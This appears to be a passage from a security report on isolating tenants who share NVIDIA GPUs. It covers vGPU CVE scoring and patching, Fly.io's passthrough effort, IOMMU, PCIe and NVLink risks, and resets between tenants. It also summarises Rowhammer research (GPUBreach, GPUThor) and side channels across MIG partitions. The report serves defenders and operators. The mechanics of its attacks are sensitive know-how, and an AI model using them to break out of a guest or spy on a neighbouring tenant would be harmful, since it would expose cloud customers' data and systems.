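Exploitability is 8.22 multiplied by four numbers. The attack vector counts as 0.55 for a local attack and 0.85 for a network attack. Low complexity counts as 0.77, and needing no help from a victim counts as 0.85. Low privileges count as 0.62, or 0.68 if scope changes. A local attack with low complexity, low privileges, no help from a victim and unchanged scope therefore scores 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 1.83.

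CVSS adds the two subscores and, if scope changes, multiplies the sum by 1.08. It caps the result at 10 and rounds it up to one decimal place.

| Attack vector | Scope | Impact | Exploitability | Before rounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Unchanged | 5.87 | 1.83 | 7.71 | 7.8 |
| Local | Changed | 6.05 | 2.01 | 8.70 | 8.8 |
| Network | Unchanged | 5.87 | 2.84 | 8.71 | 8.8 |
| Network | Changed | 6.05 | 3.11 | 9.89 | 9.9 |

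The formula gives at most 9.3 for a local attack, 9.6 for one from an adjacent network, and 9.8 for any attack with scope unchanged. So whoever scored CVE-2026-47574 at 9.9 must have rated it as a network attack with scope changed.

A score of 7.8 is less conclusive. The simplest explanation is a local attack with scope unchanged, but a local attack with high complexity and scope changed also scores 7.8. NVIDIA has used the simpler combination before, for an older plugin flaw that let a guest allocate unauthorized resources. NVIDIA's vector for that flaw, as republished by the security company Intruder, exactly matches the first row of the table.

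The tracker probably took its 7.8 from a different scorer or a different record. CVE-2026-47574 isn't the only flaw whose ratings differ, since NVIDIA rated two of the vGPU flaws medium and stack.watch shows only one as medium. NIST, the US standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database, often disagrees with NVIDIA's ratings. In NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for NVIDIA Corporation as of 07/17/2026* (2026), the two agreed on 77.5% of the values compared. In one case, NVIDIA chose "adjacent network" and NIST chose "network" because NIST's analyst lacked information. NIST's choice would raise a score rather than lower it, so that kind of disagreement doesn't explain this case.

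### Which scope fits an escape from a guest

Leaving scope unchanged is defensible. CVSS compares the component that has the flaw with the component that suffers the damage, regardless of where the attacker started. The vGPU manager's kernel driver is part of the host, so if an attacker exploits it and takes over the host's kernel, the flaw and the damage are both in the host.

But the driver on a vGPU host is supposed to keep guests apart, and control of the host's kernel usually exposes every other guest's memory too. Each guest's own operating system decides who may use its files and memory, so the damage extends beyond the vulnerable component's authority to systems that had no flaw. "Changed" is therefore the better rating for a flaw that gives a guest control of the host.

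FIRST, the organization that maintains CVSS, took this view in its worked examples, including CVE-2012-1516, in which a VMware host process similar to the vGPU plugin mishandled RPC commands from a guest. FIRST scored the flaw 9.9, with scope changed. It chose "network" for the attack vector because an attacker could send the commands remotely. A vGPU guest puts its messages in shared memory on the same machine, so "local" seems more accurate for most vGPU flaws. With low complexity, low privileges and full impact, a typical vGPU escape would then score 8.8.

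NVIDIA hasn't been consistent about CVSS scope. In May it marked scope as unchanged for CVE-2026-24200, a memory error in the vGPU manager. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026) reports that in August NVIDIA gave a score of 9.9 to a sandbox escape in OpenShell, its software for confining AI agents. A 9.9 requires scope to be marked as changed, so NVIDIA treats at least some escapes as scope changes.

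The tracker's score of 6.7 for CVE-2026-47539 fits a local attack that requires administrator rights. If those are rights inside a guest, cloud tenants normally have them from the start.

Operators can also misunderstand the term "local", which only means that the attacker must be able to run code on the machine. Every tenant on a shared vGPU server can do that, even if a closed network keeps strangers out. In a forum post titled *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, for example, a company that supports GPU servers for a financial customer asked NVIDIA whether it had to patch machines on a closed network, since the flaw had a local attack vector.

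CVSS labels both 7.8 and 8.8 as high, so the difference between them rarely affects what to patch first. A score of 9.9 is critical, which can matter a great deal if a company's rules set a shorter deadline for critical flaws. Sorting the September flaws by score would put CVE-2026-47574 ahead of CVE-2026-47498 and CVE-2026-47503, even though NVIDIA explicitly describes the latter two as attacks by a guest on host-side code. NVIDIA delivers the fixes together, so an operator loses nothing by treating all three as equally urgent.

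### Why the number rose so sharply

TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* counted 14 flaws in the May bulletin. The count rose eightfold in the four months to September. Most of the bugs had probably been there for some time, and the count rose because more people or tools were looking for them or because NVIDIA changed how it counted them.

Stack.watch lists 64 vGPU flaws so far in 2026, compared with four in 2025, an even larger increase. More than half of the 64 are the display driver flaws mentioned earlier, so the increase reflects how flaws are labeled more than any change in vGPU. The 16 flaws from September are still a large number for one bulletin.

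NVIDIA was also publishing more flaws in other products. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23284* (2025) notes that NVIDIA issued 326 CVE records over 180 days, almost two a day. In *Adobe and Nvidia Patch Dozens of Vulnerabilities*, Kovacs (2026) reported several NVIDIA advisories in August, some for critical flaws. Other vendors were also fixing many flaws. Security NEXT's headlines from August to October include 327 fixes in one version of Chrome and 76 in a version of Firefox.

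AI tools probably explain part of the wider trend. On the day of NVIDIA's bulletin, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing how fast people find vulnerabilities and which types they find. Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, adds that the flaws found with AI were more likely to allow remote code execution. These findings are about software in general, so they make it plausible that AI helped find NVIDIA's flaws but aren't evidence that it did.

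Five of the 16 flaws are Linux kernel flaws with identical descriptions, and three of those have consecutive CVE numbers. A systematic search for one type of mistake, by people or software, would produce such a group. All 50 September entries on the tracker have CVE numbers between 47492 and 47604, a range only about as large as the bulletin. This is weak evidence of a single large review, because companies often reserve CVE numbers in blocks.

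A change in how NVIDIA assigns CVE numbers could also have contributed. In 2020 it used one number, CVE-2020-5981, for five separate shader flaws that Talos had reported. If it now gives each bug its own number, including bugs its staff find, the total would rise even if neither the code nor the effort to search it had changed.

Knowing who found the 16 vGPU flaws would help to separate these explanations, but stack.watch doesn't list credits for them and WinFuture doesn't name a finder. If outside researchers found most of them, the plugin and firmware are getting more independent scrutiny than in previous years. If NVIDIA's own staff did, the bulletin is a sign of a thorough internal review, and outsiders still know little about how many flaws remain.

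### Patching a vGPU host

For Windows, the fixed driver versions are 616.56, 610.88 and 582.78, depending on the hardware. HardverFokusz lists 615.71.09 as one of the fixed versions for Linux. These are display driver versions, and a vGPU host needs the corresponding vGPU software release, which is numbered separately. In October 2025, for example, Linux driver 580.95.05 corresponded to vGPU 19.2, according to heise's *Malicious code gaps in Nvidia GPU drivers closed*.

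NVIDIA maintains several vGPU branches at once. The October 2025 fixes were in vGPU 16.12, 18.5 and 19.2. By May 2026, the official record for CVE-2026-24187 listed branches 16, 19 and 20 as vulnerable up to and including releases 16.13, 19.4 and 20.0. Operators still on branch 18 presumably had to switch branches to get further fixes, which is a bigger change than a routine update.

The vGPU manager on the host and the NVIDIA driver in each guest are installed separately, and ADGM told operators in a May advisory to update both. NVIDIA generally supports a vGPU manager with guest drivers from the same branch or the previous one, but not from a later one. A provider should therefore update the host first. Customers can then keep their older drivers for a while, although a host update that jumps several branches may force them to upgrade sooner.

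This arrangement suits a cloud provider because the provider controls the host and customers usually control their guests, so the provider can close a guest-to-host vulnerability without waiting for anyone else.

The new software takes effect only after all the vGPUs on the server stop, because the host can't replace its NVIDIA kernel modules while guests are using them, and the GSP loads its firmware when the driver starts the GPU. In practice, the operator usually reboots the machine. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, warned its members about the same problem in May, advising them to start with shared GPU systems and to expect to restart jobs or whole machines.

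Live migration can avoid most of the interruption. An operator with one empty server can move a second server's guests onto it, patch and reboot the second server, then move a third server's guests there. The destination needs the same type of GPU, a compatible vGPU manager and enough free capacity. Migration also has to copy the guest's GPU memory. Copying 48 gigabytes over a 25-gigabit network link takes at least 15 seconds, and a busy guest may pause for part of that time. If the cluster has no spare capacity, as is common with expensive GPUs, the operator has to shut guests down instead.

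Companies that use vGPU for virtual desktops may also have to wait for their software suppliers to certify a new driver. Dassault Systèmes, which makes engineering design software, certifies its products for particular driver versions. After NVIDIA's January bulletin, Dassault Systèmes' *January 2026* (2026) announced on February 10 that all its virtual desktop configurations were certified for vGPU 19.4. Customers who waited for that certification remained exposed in the meantime. NVIDIA's May bulletin then listed vGPU 19.4 as vulnerable.

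The September fixes may also have needed a follow-up within months. CVE-2026-47591, one of the 98 display driver flaws, let an unprivileged user on Linux write to memory marked read-only because of an incorrect authorization check. NVIDIA described CVE-2026-65152 in much the same way on December 7, the day after NHN Cloud disclosed its breach. The December flaw could be a case that the September patch missed, or the same mistake elsewhere in the driver.

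## Whole-GPU passthrough and Fly.io's attempt to isolate it

A host that gives each guest a whole GPU doesn't need NVIDIA's vGPU manager, so its tenants can't exploit the manager's flaws. Its isolation depends instead on the IOMMU, the connections between devices, and how well the operator cleans a GPU before the next tenant gets it. Fly.io, a small public cloud, hired two outside firms to assess these risks when it began renting out GPUs, but little of what they found is public.

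### What passthrough removes from the host

On a Linux host, the operator attaches the GPU to VFIO instead of NVIDIA's driver. The guest loads its own NVIDIA driver, which controls the GPU by writing to the card's registers. The registers appear as memory addresses (memory-mapped I/O, or MMIO), and the hypervisor maps most of them directly into the guest. No NVIDIA software on the host reads the guest's commands.

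The host still has several jobs:

- It intercepts the guest's access to the GPU's PCI configuration space, a small set of registers that control, for example, where the device's memory appears.
- It fills in the IOMMU's table for the GPU and routes the GPU's interrupts to the right guest.
- It resets the GPU between guests.

The code for these jobs is mostly the same for a GPU as for a network card, and on Linux it is open source. Both this code and the rest of the hypervisor can still have bugs. The KVM flaw that Terra Security published in November 2026 did not depend on how a guest got its GPU.

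*Glider* (Amiri Sani, Zhong and Wallach, 2014) describes what the hardware must guarantee before untrusted software can safely control a GPU. The hardware must confine the GPU's memory accesses, and the registers that the untrusted software can write to must not affect isolation. The paper is about giving ordinary programs control of the GPU, but most of its reasoning also applies to guests.

Passthrough only partly meets these conditions. The IOMMU checks the GPU's access to the server's memory, but the GPU's access to its own memory never passes through the IOMMU. This matters only once another guest gets the card. Glider left sensitive registers, such as those that load firmware, to a small trusted part of the kernel. A passthrough guest normally gets nearly all the registers, so the GPU itself has to reject dangerous requests, for example by checking NVIDIA's signature on firmware.

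Glider reduced trusted code by 35% and the attack surface by 84% on a Radeon card, and by 38% and 90% on an Intel GPU. Both GPUs are old and neither is made by NVIDIA, but the result supports the main argument for passthrough, which is that most of what a GPU driver exposes to programs is resource management that the host does not have to do.

### Fly.io's GPU Machines

Fly.io runs each customer's container inside its own small virtual machine. In *We Were Wrong About GPUs*, a February 2025 post, the company wrote that GPUs "terrified our security team". It considered them almost the worst possible peripherals because GPUs run whatever computation the customer chooses and make heavy DMA transfers, including directly to other GPUs. Both happen outside Fly.io's normal isolation boundary.

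Fly.io put GPUs on dedicated servers, so a GPU customer who escaped from a guest would not land on a machine running the company's ordinary workloads. Other GPU customers could still be on the same server. The separation limited the damage from an escape but did not make one less likely. Fly.io also paid for two very large security assessments, by the firms Atredis and Tetrel.

Fly.io also tried to offer fractions of a GPU. NVIDIA recommended a standard Kubernetes cluster in which customers would share one Linux kernel, the arrangement that makes container escapes so damaging. The alternative was a conventional hypervisor, either VMware, which NVIDIA suggested, or QEMU, which Fly.io thought would also have worked. But Fly.io wanted machines that start in milliseconds, so it used Cloud Hypervisor, a small hypervisor written in Rust that supports passthrough.

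Fly.io spent months trying to make NVIDIA's host drivers work with Cloud Hypervisor and failed. At one point its engineers edited the closed-source driver files byte by byte to make the drivers treat the hypervisor as QEMU. MIG didn't help either because, as far as Fly.io could tell, it provides an identifier for use with the host's driver, not a PCI device that a hypervisor can assign to a guest. NVIDIA's vGPU software can give a guest a MIG partition, but Fly.io couldn't get that kind of host software working.

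Fly.io therefore used passthrough at least partly because of compatibility, so its choice is only weak evidence that its security team considered vGPU less safe.

#### The cost

Fly.io has not published a total cost. In its post, the company mentions the GPUs, the assessments, the engineers' time and the poor use of the dedicated servers. Those servers could run only workloads that needed a GPU, and each had few GPUs, so they were much less busy than the company's ordinary servers. Fly.io estimated that security concerns delayed its learning about the market by a couple of months.

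The product failed mainly because of weak demand, not security. Fly.io found that most developers wanted to call a language model through an API and did not want a GPU, while customers doing serious AI work wanted clusters of H100s. It had already halved the price of its L40S cards to $1.25 an hour, according to *We're Cutting L40S Prices In Half*. In its February 2025 post, Fly.io promised that GPU Machines would stay, but a customer later reported in *GPU migration*, on the company's forum, that Fly.io had sent a notice that it would end them on July 31, 2026.

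The case shows that a careful provider has large fixed costs before it rents out its first GPU. A big cloud can spread the cost of a security assessment over many thousands of GPUs, which a small company can't do.

#### What the assessments found

Fly.io wrote in the post that its security director, Matthew Braun, was preparing a write-up of the assessments. Neither firm's full report appears to be public. In *Shared-GPU Security Learnings from Fly.io*, a short conference talk in July 2025, Braun (2025) promised conclusions and recommendations from the work.

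A third-party summary of Braun's talk lists attacks between PCIe devices, firmware that persists after a tenant leaves, and attacks from one GPU to another over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. Its one concrete finding is that data-center technicians had installed NVLink cables that Fly.io had not authorized. The summary doesn't mention anyone escaping from a guest, but it is short and could easily have omitted that.

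### Missing or loose IOMMU mappings

Passthrough on Linux is unlikely to run without an IOMMU by mistake, because VFIO by default refuses to give a guest a device that has no IOMMU protection. If the IOMMU's tables are correct, the GPU can reach only its own guest's memory. The GPU shares data structures with the guest's own driver, so corrupting them, as Lin and colleagues did, would give the attacker control of a kernel that the tenant already controls.

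The risk is greater when the host takes the GPU back. Operators often use the Linux setting iommu=pt to improve performance. It gives the host's own devices unrestricted access to memory but doesn't loosen the limits on a device assigned to a guest. Under this setting, those limits no longer apply if the operator attaches the returned GPU to the host's NVIDIA driver, perhaps for a health check. A GPU that the previous tenant had tampered with could then attack the host, unless a reset had removed the tampering.

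There appears to be no public case of a cloud tenant using a bad IOMMU mapping to get from an NVIDIA GPU to the host. However, *IOTLB-SC* (2022) showed that an IOMMU can leak information even while it is separating devices. The IOMMU keeps recent address translations in a cache, which several devices may share. In the experiment, a virtual machine had a passed-through network card, and an FPGA (a chip with programmable circuits) on the same IOMMU probed the cache for traces of the card's activity. Such a leak can show when a neighbor is busy, but it doesn't let an attacker read or change the neighbor's memory. The experiment did not test whether a GPU could probe the cache in the same way.

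### Direct traffic between PCIe devices

The IOMMU can only check traffic that reaches it. In a large GPU server, several GPUs and network cards often connect to the CPU through a shared PCIe switch. If a guest makes its GPU write to an address that belongs to another device on the same switch, the switch may deliver the write directly instead of sending it through the IOMMU, which is closer to the CPU.

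PCIe access control services (ACS) can prevent this by making the switch send such requests up to the IOMMU first. Linux uses the ACS settings to sort devices into IOMMU groups. If the hardware can't isolate two devices from each other, Linux puts them in the same group, and VFIO won't assign them to different guests. Some users install an unofficial kernel patch that makes Linux put such devices in separate groups, even though the hardware still lets them communicate.

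A related feature, address translation services (ATS), lets a device get a translation from the IOMMU, store it, and mark later memory requests as already translated. The IOMMU normally accepts marked requests without checking their addresses. A malicious device could therefore mark a request for an address that the IOMMU never approved, though with a GPU the attacker would probably need control of the firmware or hardware, not just the driver.

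Operators may want to loosen these controls because network cards often read GPU memory directly in AI training, and sending that traffic through the IOMMU slows it down. Turning ACS off is reasonable on a server with one tenant, but on a shared server it may let one tenant's devices reach another's.

NVIDIA's guide to Fabric Manager, its software for configuring the connections between GPUs, gives an example of the danger. If a guest controls an NVSwitch, the chip that connects GPUs over NVLink, the hypervisor has to filter the guest's writes to the switch's registers. The filter covers only writes from the CPU, so a GPU that can reach the switch could make a forbidden write by DMA. NVIDIA therefore tells operators to make sure that no other PCIe device the guest controls can reach the switch.

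Fly.io's assessors may have tested attacks of this kind. No public test shows one working between tenants' NVIDIA GPUs in a commercial cloud.

### NVLink and NVSwitch

NVLink traffic does not use PCIe, so neither the IOMMU nor ACS can stop it. Fly.io's unauthorized cables could have let this traffic pass between two GPUs assigned to different customers. Fly.io's price post lists the A10, the L40S and two versions of the A100. The A10 and L40S don't support NVLink, so the cables were presumably on A100s.

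On NVIDIA's HGX servers, which usually have eight GPUs, the operator can't simply leave the cables out, because NVSwitches connect all the GPUs. NVIDIA supports three ways to divide them among guests:

| Model | What the guest gets | What controls the switches |
|---|---|---|
| Full passthrough | GPUs and some of the switches | Fabric Manager in the guest, within limits set by the hypervisor |
| Shared NVSwitch | GPUs only | Fabric Manager in a trusted service virtual machine |
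| vGPU | SR-IOV virtual functions of the GPUs | Fabric Manager on the vGPU host |

Full passthrough is easier to set up but wastes bandwidth. On an A100 server, a guest with two GPUs gets one switch and can use only two of the twelve links on each GPU. NVIDIA recommends the shared model, which gives smaller guests full bandwidth but requires the closest integration with the hypervisor. According to NVIDIA's *Known Limitations*, operators who want to split an eight-GPU server between two guests this way must write their own Fabric Manager client. The cloud platform OpenNebula has built such an integration.

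In the shared model, Fabric Manager programs the switches to deny a guest access to GPUs outside its partition. On A100 servers, it configures everything before the guest starts, and the guest doesn't need to contact it afterward. Starting with the H100, GPUs in a guest send special packets over NVLink to Fabric Manager in the service virtual machine, partly because the switches can now do some of a training job's arithmetic and have to be reconfigured as the job's needs change.

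Passthrough therefore still leaves some NVIDIA software handling messages from the tenant's side. A tenant who could forge these packets and exploit a bug in Fabric Manager might gain control of switches that serve every guest on the server. The tenant would still be inside the service virtual machine, not on the host. No such attack is public, and NVIDIA's guide doesn't explain how Fabric Manager checks the packets.

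Blackwell systems keep the same basic division of control. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a study of the newer B300, describes host-side software that programs a partition of the NVSwitch fabric before the tenant's machine starts. According to NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management*, each link belongs to only one tenant. On older systems, the operator can check the partitioning with nvswitch-audit, which reads the switches' routing tables and shows which GPUs can reach each other. NVIDIA recommends running it whenever a partition starts or ends, but it doesn't support the B200.

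#### Tests and flaws

*NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025), the best public test of NVLink between virtual machines, found a leak. The researchers rented virtual machines on Google Cloud servers with eight V100s. The machines had separate GPUs, but an unused NVLink still connected the GPUs. Counters on the attacker's GPU recorded traffic from both machines. The researchers could identify from the pattern which 3D character the other machine was rendering, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false identifications) above 88%.

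NVIDIA had released a driver update that could restrict access to the counters, but the researchers avoided the restriction by installing an older driver in their own guest. The victim didn't have to change anything. With passthrough, the attacker chooses the driver in their guest, so a restriction in that driver can't protect other tenants. The restriction has to be in the hardware, in firmware the guest can't replace, or on the host.

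The attack revealed the neighbor's activity but did not let the researchers read its memory or take over the host. Zhang and colleagues did not test NVSwitch, so the result doesn't show whether partitions on newer servers leak in the same way. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026), a survey of such fabrics, warns that tenants who can't access each other's memory may still compete for buffers and ports in a switch. This competition can slow a neighbor down and sometimes reveal what it is doing.

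NVIDIA has disclosed at least one flaw in the switches' configuration. NIST's *CVE-2025-23302 Detail* describes a misconfiguration of the LS10, the Hopper-generation NVSwitch chip, that could let an attacker set an unsafe debug access level. NVIDIA lists only denial of service as the possible result and does not say whether a tenant could exploit the flaw.

Operators' mistakes may be a bigger risk than flaws in the chips. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, tested 25 GPU clouds in 2026, and *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes two that had partitioned their InfiniBand networks incorrectly. InfiniBand connects servers rather than the GPUs inside a server, but it also relies on the operator to program partitions. One provider gave the testers their own partition but left the default one active, so the testers could see 532 hostnames and endpoints, including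 other customers'.

### Reset and firmware between tenants

A GPU keeps its power when a guest shuts down, as long as the server stays on. *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (2016) describes how, under passthrough, a new tenant could therefore read what the previous one had left in GPU memory. If the previous tenant was an AI company, that could include model weights or customers' prompts.

NVIDIA's procedures for HGX servers include a reset between tenants, but the order depends on the generation. On an A100 server using the shared model, the operator does the following:

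1. After a guest shuts down, deactivate its partition and reset its GPUs.
2. Before the next guest starts, reset the selected GPUs again and attach them to the service virtual machine.
3. Activate the new partition, then detach the GPUs from the service virtual machine.
4. Start the guest without another reset, which would disable the NVLinks.

Step 4 may require changing the hypervisor, since many hypervisors automatically reset a device before giving it to a guest. If an operator disables all automatic resets to keep NVLink working and then forgets to reset a GPU explicitly, the next tenant could receive it in the state the previous tenant left it. The procedure is simpler from the H100 on because the GPUs no longer have to be attached to the service virtual machine, but the operator still has to reset them after shutdown if the guest didn't.

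Resetting a GPU doesn't verify its firmware. The guest's driver loads the GSP's firmware each time it starts, so changes to that firmware shouldn't outlast a proper reset. But the VBIOS, the firmware that prepares the card for use, is in permanent storage, and some settings also persist. For example, an administrator in the guest can usually turn off memory error correction, and the card keeps that setting after a reboot. The launch and shutdown sequences in NVIDIA's guide don't include steps for verifying the VBIOS or restoring such settings, so operators have to add them.

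NVIDIA has confirmed one VBIOS flaw that could let a tenant put a GPU into a bad state. According to NIST's *CVE-2024-0141 Detail* (2025), someone with "tenant level GPU access" to an eight-GPU Hopper HGX server could do this with an unsupported write, causing denial of service. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0141* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 6.8, with scope changed. NVIDIA did not disclose whether the bad state survived a reset. A later VBIOS flaw, described in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23301* (2025), allowed unsafe debugging access and scored 4.2.

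According to NVIDIA's description, neither flaw let an attacker plant code that would remain for the next tenant. No tenant is publicly known to have done this to an NVIDIA data-center GPU. Signature checks should make it difficult, and Braun's interest in persistent firmware doesn't mean the assessors achieved it.

The risk is better documented for NVIDIA's BlueField network cards, which contain a small Arm computer with its own operating system. Nanos and colleagues warn that changes to that system persist after the server is reinstalled. By default, an administrator on the server can access the card's Arm computer and install new software on it. The testers found at least one provider that had left this access open to a tenant. They recommend blocking the access and reinstalling the card's software and firmware between customers. A customer who rents the whole server without a hypervisor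 can often reach the network card this way, but a guest with only a passed-through GPU normally can't.

The largest clouds publish few details about how they reset GPUs and check firmware between tenants. According to the summary of Braun's talk, they design custom hardware to isolate GPUs, while Fly.io had to use commodity servers. Practices vary widely among smaller providers. Nanos and colleagues found machines that had passed from one tenant to another without a fresh installation. They consider it risky to rely on virtual machines alone to separate tenants, though less risky than relying on containers. They add that leading AI labs generally rent entire physical clusters. This avoids sharing the cluster with other tenants, but the lab still has to trust the provider to have cleaned the firmware that the previous customer could reach.

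## Attacks through GPU hardware that tenants share

Tenants on the same GPU share some of its hardware, which can put them at risk even if the vGPU manager has no flaws. Researchers have used this hardware to corrupt GPU memory, take over a server's kernel, and work out which AI model a neighbor is running. Most of their experiments crossed only a boundary between processes or MIG partitions. The few that crossed a virtual machine boundary revealed a neighbor's activity but not the contents of its memory.

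### How flipped bits open up GPU memory

Memory chips store each bit as a small electrical charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses one row so rapidly that charge leaks from the rows next to it. This can flip bits in those rows, which lets the program change memory it has no permission to write. Researchers had used Rowhammer against CPU memory for about a decade before a team at the University of Toronto flipped bits on an NVIDIA GPU in 2025 and used the flips to make AI models less accurate.

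In GPUBreach, published in May 2026, Lin and colleagues aimed the flips at the GPU's page tables. A flip can change the physical address in one of the attacker's own entries so that it points to a page containing more page-table entries. The attacker's program can then edit those entries as if they were its own data and give itself access to any part of the GPU's memory, including other programs' pages.

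The hard part was getting a page table into the right place, because a given card's bits flip only at certain weak spots. The driver stores page tables in regions of 2 MB and keeps the first region well away from programs' data. It places a new region among ordinary data only when the previous one is full. With the usual 2 MB pages, each entry takes up 16 bytes, so filling a region requires far more memory than the card has:

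(2 MB ÷ 16 bytes) × 2 MB = 256 GB

Entries for 4 KB pages take up 8 bytes, and with pages that small the attacker needs much less:

(2 MB ÷ 8 bytes) × 4 KB = 1 GB

The researchers obtained small pages through unified virtual memory (UVM), an NVIDIA feature that moves pages between CPU and GPU memory as programs need them. The attack therefore doesn't work where UVM is off.

The tests used an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. Hammering six of its memory banks produced 34 bit flips, nine of them in useful positions, and the search took about three hours per useful flip. Once the attacker knew of a vulnerable memory location, the attack took 17 seconds on average. The step that redirects a page-table entry worked in 22 of 50 attempts, and the program could repeat it until it succeeded.

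With access to all the GPU's memory, the researchers recovered another program's secret key in 44 of 1,000 key exchanges and copied a language model's weights. They also changed a single instruction in NVIDIA's math library, which cut the accuracy of five image classifiers from 57–80% to about 0.1%. Checking the classifiers' weights would not have revealed this attack, because it changed the library and not the weights.

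These attacks crossed the boundary between processes. They would also work between containers that share a GPU and its driver, but the researchers did not try to cross a virtual machine boundary.

### From the GPU to the server's kernel

The researchers got from the GPU to the server through the queue that the GSP uses to send messages to the driver. The queue is in the server's memory, but a GPU page-table entry can refer to that memory too, so the attacker could overwrite a message before the driver read it. Each message includes the number of queue entries it occupies. The driver copied that many entries into a buffer with room for 16 without checking the number, so a larger number overwrote adjacent kernel data. NVIDIA's vGPU plugin has had the same kind of bug, but the false length came from a guest.

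The IOMMU was enabled but allowed the writes because the GPU needs access to the queue. The researchers found dozens of other places where the driver used values from the GPU without checking them. Two similar attacks from 2026, GDDRHammer and GeForge, also gained control of the server, but with the IOMMU disabled.

GPUBreach assumes that the attacker has already learned certain kernel addresses through another leak. The flaw in the driver doesn't depend on the GPU model. The researchers saw no bit flips on a laptop RTX 3080 or on an L4, a data-center card, but when they simulated flips on those cards, the attack on the server's kernel worked there too. NVIDIA could block the attack on the kernel by making the driver check everything it receives from the GPU, even if the memory chips remained vulnerable.

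### Error-correcting memory is not a complete defense

Lin and colleagues reported GPUBreach to NVIDIA in November 2025. NVIDIA replied that it might update its security notice on Rowhammer, which recommends turning on error-correcting code (ECC) memory. The GPUBreach tests ran with ECC off, which is realistic because the researchers found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. ECC uses about 6% of the card's memory and can slow programs by up to 10%.

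ECC stores extra bits that the GPU uses to check its data. On these cards it can correct one flipped bit or detect two in each small block of data, probably 16 bytes. If three bits in a block flip, it may "correct" the wrong bit and pass on bad data as good.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, September 2026) showed that attackers can get past ECC. Earlier attacks spent much of their time accessing decoy rows, which divert the chip's built-in defense against Rowhammer. GPUThor accesses the rows next to its target much more often than the decoys. It produced about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte on an A6000, compared with 758 for the best earlier attack, and about 378,000 on an A5000.

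With ECC on, the A6000 had an uncorrectable error about once an hour. Each error stopped every program on the GPU and left the card unusable until someone reset it. The researchers also gained elevated privileges with ECC on. Some triple-bit flips went undetected. When the GPU detected a double-bit flip, it kept running for about 10 milliseconds, long enough for the attacker's program to use the corrupted data.

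Only the A6000 was tested with ECC on, because the researchers rented the other three models from a cloud provider that didn't offer the setting. That provider's customers could not have followed NVIDIA's advice. The researchers reported the attack to NVIDIA in April 2026, and NVIDIA asked them to keep the findings secret until August 25, when it planned to publish a security notice. Like GPUBreach, GPUThor started from an ordinary program and did not cross a virtual machine boundary.

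### What MIG partitions still share

All MIG partitions on a GPU still share some of its hardware. The attacks on MIG described here use that shared hardware to send or infer information, not to read or change another partition's memory. In a covert channel, two cooperating programs signal to each other across a boundary that should separate them. In a side channel, the attacker learns something from a victim who isn't cooperating. Side channels are usually the bigger worry for a cloud customer, because a covert channel works only if the attacker already has code running on the victim's side.

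#### Address translations and memory barriers

In 2023, researchers reported that MIG did not partition the last-level translation lookaside buffer (TLB), which stores recently used address translations. A program could fill part of the TLB with its own entries and later check which ones had disappeared, a sign that another partition had used that part. *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) reports that this let an attacker on an Ampere GPU identify a neighbor's neural network, but only while the model was loading. According to NVIDIA, Hopper GPUs mitigate the leak.

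Gu and colleagues found a different leak on Hopper, in the cache that MIG does partition. They confirmed that a program can't push another partition's data out of the cache. But a memory barrier, an instruction that makes earlier memory operations finish before later ones start, slows certain reads in the other partitions by less than 1%. An attacker can measure this slowdown by timing many reads at once.

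Most AI software rarely uses barriers directly, but on Hopper the system issues them each time a program launches new work on the GPU. One run of a small language model involved about 19,000 launches, and their timing differs between models. On an H100, the attack identified, with an F1 score of about 94%, which of 20 language models a neighbor was running. For one model, it also found the exact number of tokens in the answer 97.4% of the time, provided the neighbor processed one prompt at a time.

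The attack also worked on an H200. On the older A100 and A30, launches don't trigger barriers, so the researchers could build only a covert channel. In all these tests, the attacker and victim were users of the same system with separate MIG partitions, and the paper does not describe a test between virtual machines.

#### Page migration on the GH200

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, October 2026) studies NVIDIA's GH200, which combines an Arm CPU and a Hopper GPU in one module. The GPU can read the CPU's memory directly, and hardware counters record how often it reads each region. After 256 accesses, the driver moves the page in use to the GPU's own memory, where access is faster.

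The GPU has 256 of these counters, and all MIG partitions share them. If a neighbor's activity takes over a counter the attacker was using, the attacker's page fails to move when expected. The partitions also share the driver that moves the pages, so a busy neighbor delays the attacker's page moves. An attacker can detect both effects by timing its own memory accesses.

The counters provided a covert channel of 8,500 bits per second with a 1.5% error rate. A channel based on the driver's delays was almost as fast but worked in only about half the runs. An attacker could also use the delays as a side channel to identify, with up to 94% accuracy, which of 20 language models a neighbor was running. The same method identified ordinary CPU programs with up to 89% accuracy, so a neighbor could be exposed without using the GPU.

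The attacker and victim in PAGE404 had separate containers and MIG partitions but shared one driver and operating system. The attack therefore crossed a MIG boundary but not a virtual machine boundary. NVIDIA told the researchers it did not consider the leak a security issue because the information was coarse and untrusted tenants do not share NVLink. The researchers answered that the attack doesn't require sharing NVLink.

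NVIDIA is right that the information is coarse. The 94% accuracy was for choosing among 20 known models on the same machine that supplied the training data. When the researchers trained their classifier on one provider's GH200 and tested it on another's, accuracy fell to 72%. A tenant might also be running a model that isn't among the 20. Still, a MIG customer could reasonably expect other tenants to learn nothing of this kind.

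Other parts of the GPU also leak information across MIG partitions. *Veiled Pathways* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes covert and side channels through parts outside the compute cores, including one that uses frequency scaling in the GPU's memory. Gu and colleagues point out that all partitions share the PCIe connection to the CPU, which also leaks information, although this leak is noisier and reveals little when a model fits entirely in GPU memory. NVIDIA fixed the insecure MIG setting in CVE-2026-24197 with a driver update, but an update may not be enough to stop leaks that come from the chip's design.

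### A leak between virtual machines under vGPU

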